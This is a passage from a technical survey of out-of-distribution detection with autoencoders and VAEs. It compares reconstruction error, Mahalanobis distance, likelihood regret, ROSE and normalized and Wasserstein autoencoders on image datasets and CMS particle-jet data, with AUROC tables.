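In simulations, adding the VAE reduced the average distance from the goal from 9.23 to 5.37 when the robot handled cloth, from 1.39 to 1.01 with rope and from 0.39 to 0.36 with small particles. Each figure averages only five scenes and uses the best of four weights for that task. With a weight of 0.125, the result on particles was worse than without the VAE. Jing and Boularias expected the VAE to fail on states missing from its training data. They did not compare its errors on familiar and unfamiliar states, so the better planning is only indirect evidence that it failed on the unfamiliar ones.

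One VAE reconstructs the features that a pretrained network extracts from an image instead of the pixels. This may help detect unfamiliar images, but it isn't guaranteed to, since You et al. found that networks trained to reconstruct such features also learned to reproduce defects.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight standard detectors, including an autoencoder, on faults in a simulated lunar lander. The autoencoder's mean AUROC over nine kinds of fault was 0.705, the fifth best, while the best method reached 0.874. The inputs were sensor readings, not images, but Mittag and colleagues name the same main limitation, that an autoencoder can reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs too well.

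Particle physics offers another example. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* reports that the CMS experiment has put two anomaly detectors built on autoencoders into the first stage of its trigger, which selects collisions within 4 microseconds. Physicists cannot later study a collision that no part of the trigger selects.

### Worse than guessing

In three studies, models trained on CIFAR-10 usually reconstructed unfamiliar SVHN images with less error than CIFAR-10 images. Yong and colleagues and *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* both reported an AUROC below 0.05 for plain reconstruction error. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* reported 0.175 for an autoencoder and 0.191 for a VAE. Reconstruction error did much better with clothing as the familiar data and digits as the unfamiliar data, where squared error reached an AUROC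 of at least 0.75 in the first two studies.

Flagging images with small reconstruction errors instead of large ones would not solve the problem. The CIFAR-10 models in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* detected random noise images perfectly (AUROC of 1) by their large errors, and the reversed rule would miss all of them.

Researchers have tried two ways to detect unfamiliar images when reconstruction error fails. One computes a different score from the same trained model, so its success shows that ordinary training had left information about the training set in the model. The other changes the training, so its success shows what the architecture could learn but not what the model had learned from ordinary training.

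### Distance between codes

The simplest new score looks at the code as well as the reconstruction. Denouden and colleagues noted that reconstruction error misses anomalies whose codes are far from the training codes but which still lie close to the surface of images that the model can produce. They added the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code $z$ is from the average training code $\bar z$, taking into account how much the codes vary in each direction:

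$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\bar z)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\bar z)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training codes. If they have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a code two units from the average is at a distance of 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. The combined score is

$$\alpha\, D_M(z) + \beta\,\ell(x,\hat x)$$

where $\ell$ is the reconstruction error. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put both parts on the same scale by dividing each by its standard deviation on familiar validation images.

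Measuring how far an input's code is from the average training code can detect unfamiliar inputs that the model reconstructs well. For example, PCA reconstructs the point (100, 100) without error, but the point's code is about 141 units from the average. If the training codes have a standard deviation of 1, that distance is large enough to identify the point as unfamiliar.

The combined score is less reliable on images. Xiao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.877 for detecting digits with a VAE trained on clothing, but only 0.279 for SVHN and 0.027 for MNIST with a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 encoder probably gives simple images codes near the average, so the distance cannot compensate for their small reconstruction errors. With a VAE trained on SVHN, the same score detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.955. Like reconstruction error alone, it therefore finds complex images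 among simple ones but not the reverse.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues' own score, likelihood regret, measures how well the encoder handles a particular image. An encoder has to produce codes for all images with one set of weights. For any single image, a search can usually find a code distribution that gives a better ELBO. Likelihood regret is the improvement:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{\mu,\sigma}\,\mathcal{L}(x;\mu,\sigma) - \mathcal{L}(x;\mu_x,\sigma_x)$$

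$\mathcal{L}$ is the ELBO with the trained decoder held fixed, and $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the encoder's outputs for the image. The procedure is:

1. Estimate the image's likelihood using the trained encoder.
2. Adjust the encoder for this one image by 100 steps of gradient descent on its weights. A variant leaves the weights alone and adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ directly for 300 steps.
3. Estimate the likelihood again and subtract the first estimate.

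As in the likelihood ratio for hierarchical VAEs, the subtraction cancels $\log p(x)$, the quantity that makes likelihood misleading:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\text{encoder}}\,\|\,p(z|x)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\text{refitted}}\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

Here $p(z|x)$ is the true posterior, the distribution of codes given the image. Xiao and colleagues estimate likelihoods with a tighter bound than the ELBO, so the identity holds only approximately.

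For example, refitting might raise a garment's ELBO from −1,200 to −1,195 nats and a digit's from −900 to −860. The digit has the higher likelihood both times, so a threshold on likelihood would flag the garment. But the digit's regret is 40 nats and the garment's is only 5, so a threshold on regret would flag the digit.

In a first test, likelihood regret reached an AUROC of 0.999 for clothing against digits, compared with 0.165 for likelihood. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it reached 0.876, compared with 0.161 for likelihood. The next table gives the results of a larger test with 5,000 images from each dataset. The complexity correction in the table is the score of Serrà and colleagues, computed with PNG files.

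| Training dataset | Unseen images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.946 | 0.988 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.714 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.691 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.994 |

The complexity correction did better than likelihood regret on SVHN but failed almost completely on noise. Likelihood regret did not fail this badly on any dataset, though it was weak on faces and on LSUN, a large collection of photographs. Xiao and colleagues point out that the textures in these two datasets resemble those in CIFAR-10.

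### What the encoder retains

Likelihood regret also works when the datasets are swapped. A VAE trained on SVHN house numbers detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.924. In both cases, images from the dataset the VAE had trained on had the smaller regret. Simplicity cannot explain both results, because an image is equally simple whichever dataset the model trained on. The score must reflect something that each VAE learned from its own training set.

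Most of the reconstructions looked the same after refitting, yet the gain in likelihood separated the datasets well. A good reconstruction of a house number therefore does not show that the VAE treats it like a CIFAR-10 image.

When Xiao and colleagues refitted the decoder along with the encoder, the AUROC dropped to 0.124 for clothing against digits and 0.195 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, about as bad as using likelihood. A decoder refitted to a single image can fit almost any image, familiar or not. With the decoder fixed, only a better code can improve the fit, so the regret measures how well the trained encoder suits the image.

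The weight β on the KL term affects detection by likelihood regret much less than it affects the reconstructions. For β from 0.1 to 10, the AUROC stayed between 0.948 and 0.997 for clothing against digits and between 0.835 and 0.873 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

The poor results on LSUN and CelebA suggest that the encoder adapted mostly to the textures and contrasts of its training images. None of the results show that it has learned about objects. Upside-down copies of the training images would be a useful test here too.

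### ROSE

Choi and colleagues propose a faster score, ROSE, which estimates how strongly a new image would pull on the model's weights. Imagine adding the image to the $N$ training images and changing the weights by a small amount $\Delta$. With $s = \nabla_\theta \log p(x|\theta)$ as the gradient of the image's log-likelihood, the total log-likelihood changes by about

$$s^T\Delta - \tfrac{N}{2}\,\Delta^T F \Delta$$

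The first term is the gain on the new image and the second is the loss on the training images, whose likelihood was already at its maximum. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average of $ss^T$ over the training images. The best change is $\Delta = F^{-1}s/N$, and it produces a gain of $s^TF^{-1}s/(2N)$. Dropping the constant factor leaves the score

$$S(x) = s^T F^{-1} s$$

With a single weight, $F$ is the average squared gradient over the training images. If $F$ is 4, a new image with a gradient of 2 scores $2^2/4 = 1$, which is the average score for training images. An image with a gradient of 10 scores 25.

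A real network has millions of weights, so $F$ is too large to invert directly. Choi and colleagues approximate it separately for each layer, compute a score per layer, and standardise that score using its mean and standard deviation on training images. ROSE is the largest of these standardised scores, or zero if all are negative.

ROSE computes the approximation of $F$ only once, so each test image requires a single backward pass through the network instead of a hundred steps of refitting. On one graphics card, ROSE processed about 110 images a second, fast enough for ordinary video, while likelihood regret processed about 2.5.

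The table compares the AUROCs of the two scores on Choi and colleagues' models. They did not run likelihood regret on Glow, because that score depends on a VAE's bottleneck.

| Training dataset | Unseen images | ROSE, VAE | Likelihood regret, VAE | ROSE, Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.995 | 0.964 | 0.562 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.518 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.907 | 0.953 | 0.940 |
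| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.778 | 0.682 | 0.694 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.526 | 0.513 | 0.730 |

For the VAE, Choi and colleagues computed ROSE from the gradients of the encoder's convolutional layers. Like likelihood regret, ROSE therefore uses information about the training set contained in the encoder. On LSUN, though, both scores perform close to chance.

The pattern is different for Glow, where ROSE barely separates digits from clothing. The layers of a flow trained on clothing may predict a digit's pixels so easily that they need little adjustment, but that wouldn't explain why ROSE reaches 0.940 on house numbers, which a flow trained on CIFAR-10 also predicts easily. The choice of layers offers a partial explanation. Choi and colleagues used only Glow's 1×1 convolutions, and including the coupling networks raised the result on digits from 0.562 to 0.733 but lowered it on several other datasets.

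ROSE also responds to image properties unrelated to content. When Choi and colleagues changed the brightness of CelebA faces, the AUROC for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.774 at slightly reduced brightness to 0.976 at 1.8 times the original brightness. Because the faces were the same, the score must depend largely on low-level properties.

### Training against good reconstructions of outliers

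*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* changes the training instead of the score. Its normalized autoencoder turns the reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ into a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\,e^{-\ell(x)/T}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-\ell(x)/T}\,dx$$

$T$ is a temperature that sets how quickly density falls as the error grows. The constant $\Omega$ makes the total probability equal to one, so a small error on one image lowers the density of all the others. Maximising the likelihood of the training images now has two effects, visible in the gradient of the loss:

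$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x')\big]\Big)$$

The first term lowers the error on training images, as in any autoencoder, and the second raises the error on images $x'$ drawn from the model's own distribution.

An example with only three possible pictures shows the effect. With $T = 1$, suppose a garment and a digit each have an error of 1, and a picture of static has an error of 10. The model then gives the garment and the digit a probability of about 50% each. About half of its samples are the digit, so training raises the digit's error. Once that error reaches 5, the garment has a probability of 98%.

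The hard part is finding the outliers that the network reconstructs well. The method first searches randomly for a code that decodes to an image with a small error. It then changes the image's pixels in small, noisy steps that tend to reduce the error further. This resembles Bouman and Heskes's search for such outliers, except that training then stops the network from reconstructing the ones it finds so well.

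The table gives the AUROC of reconstruction error for models trained on CIFAR-10, all with the same network architecture.

| Unseen images | Autoencoder | VAE | Normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.175 | 0.191 | 0.920 |
| Constant grey | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.963 |
| CelebA | 0.655 | 0.662 | 0.887 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.819 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The improvement extends to faces, where likelihood regret and ROSE were weak. It also solves the case An and Cho found in 2015, in which a single digit is missing from the training set.

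| Unseen digit | VAE, An and Cho | Autoencoder | VAE | Normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.391 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.661 | 0.860 | 0.949 |
| 7 | 0.596 | 0.542 | 0.774 | 0.975 |
| 9 | 0.545 | 0.537 | 0.721 | 0.934 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.731 | 0.677 | 0.839 | 0.955 |

These networks began as ordinary autoencoders, and the additional training removed most of their ability to redraw the missing digit. The architecture can evidently reconstruct nine digits well and the tenth poorly, but ordinary training doesn't reward this. Similarly, ordinary training didn't reward the flows of Kirichenko and colleagues for separating datasets that they had the capacity to separate.

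Detection depends heavily on the samples used. In one comparison, the search for outliers started from the training images instead of decoded codes and ran for only a few steps. It stayed close to familiar digits, and the mean AUROC was 0.679, practically the same as for the plain autoencoder.

### The Wasserstein version

The CMS Collaboration met the same problem with sprays of particles called jets. It trained a small autoencoder on simulated jets from top quarks, each described by eight numbers, to detect jets that also contained invisible dark matter. The AUROC rose early in training but had fallen to about 0.5 by the time the reconstruction error on top-quark jets reached its minimum. Shrinking the code from six numbers to as few as two did not help.

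A normalized autoencoder did better at first, but its training was unstable. Its loss is the average reconstruction error on training examples minus the average error on the model's samples. The network can lower this difference without limit by increasing the error on the samples, and eventually both errors diverged. A modified loss, which is smallest when the two averages are equal, prevented this divergence. But after about 4,000 passes through the data, the region of low error began to spread beyond the training data, and detection got worse even though the two averages stayed equal.

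The collaboration therefore uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the positions of the training examples and the samples, rather than their reconstruction errors. This is the average distance that the points in one set must move to coincide with those in another, when the points are paired to make that average as small as possible. If the training examples are at 0 and 1 and the samples at 0 and 4, the distance is $(0+3)/2 = 1.5$, even if all four points have the same reconstruction error. The distance rose just as detection began to fail, even though it is calculated without any anomalies.

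The Wasserstein normalized autoencoder minimises the distance directly. Its training was stable, and it detected the unusual jets at least as well as the earlier versions. It performed equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so it did not need a bottleneck. After training on the dark-matter jets, it also identified top-quark jets as unfamiliar, which the plain autoencoder had failed to do.

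Training can take up to ten times as long as for the normalized autoencoder, but using the trained model takes no more computation than using a plain autoencoder. The number of dimensions is a greater obstacle for images. The error in estimating the distance from $n$ examples generally shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes 256 times as many examples with eight numbers per jet, and $2^{784}$ times as many with 784 freely varying pixels. The collaboration suggests avoiding this growth in the number of examples with an approximation that averages distances measured along many individual directions.

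### Tuning on a few pairs of datasets

These scores may succeed partly because of the datasets on which researchers developed them. Clothing versus digits and CIFAR-10 versus SVHN were already the standard examples of failure, so a new method had to do well on them to attract attention.

How well these methods detect unfamiliar images can depend on the width of the VAE. With Choi and colleagues' VAE trained on CIFAR-10, ROSE had an AUROC of 0.907 on SVHN at the width they used throughout, but 0.809 at half that width, 0.851 at twice the width and 0.822 at four times. The AUROC of likelihood regret fell from 0.875 to 0.790 when Xiao and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 model four times as wide. They attribute the drop to overfitting, which makes the encoder handle unseen CIFAR-10 images less well.

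The comparisons between methods also involve tuning. One competing method that Choi and colleagues tested subtracts the likelihood under a second model trained on noisy copies of the images. They chose its settings by its results on MNIST, which was also one of the unseen test datasets. Even with this advantage, its AUROC for faces under the CIFAR-10 VAE ranged from 0.010 to 0.870 depending only on the brightness of the faces.

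Choi and colleagues reproduced the main results for likelihood regret with their own VAEs, obtaining 0.964 and 0.953 on the two standard pairs, where Xiao and colleagues had measured 0.988 and 0.875. On LSUN, however, the result fell from 0.691 to 0.513, possibly because the two groups trained their models or cropped the photographs differently.

This objection applies least to the normalized autoencoder, because its settings were chosen using outliers that did not appear in the corresponding test. These were MNIST digits with black borders for the CIFAR-10 models and constant grey images for the held-out digits. But digits on black are simple images, as are house numbers and grey squares, so this choice may have favoured settings that suppress simple outliers in particular.

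A user who has only familiar images can run a version of An and Cho's experiment by leaving one category out of the training set, training the model on the rest and checking whether the alarm detects the missing category. The held-out images have the same format, lighting and background as the training images, so the alarm cannot succeed by detecting differences in those features.
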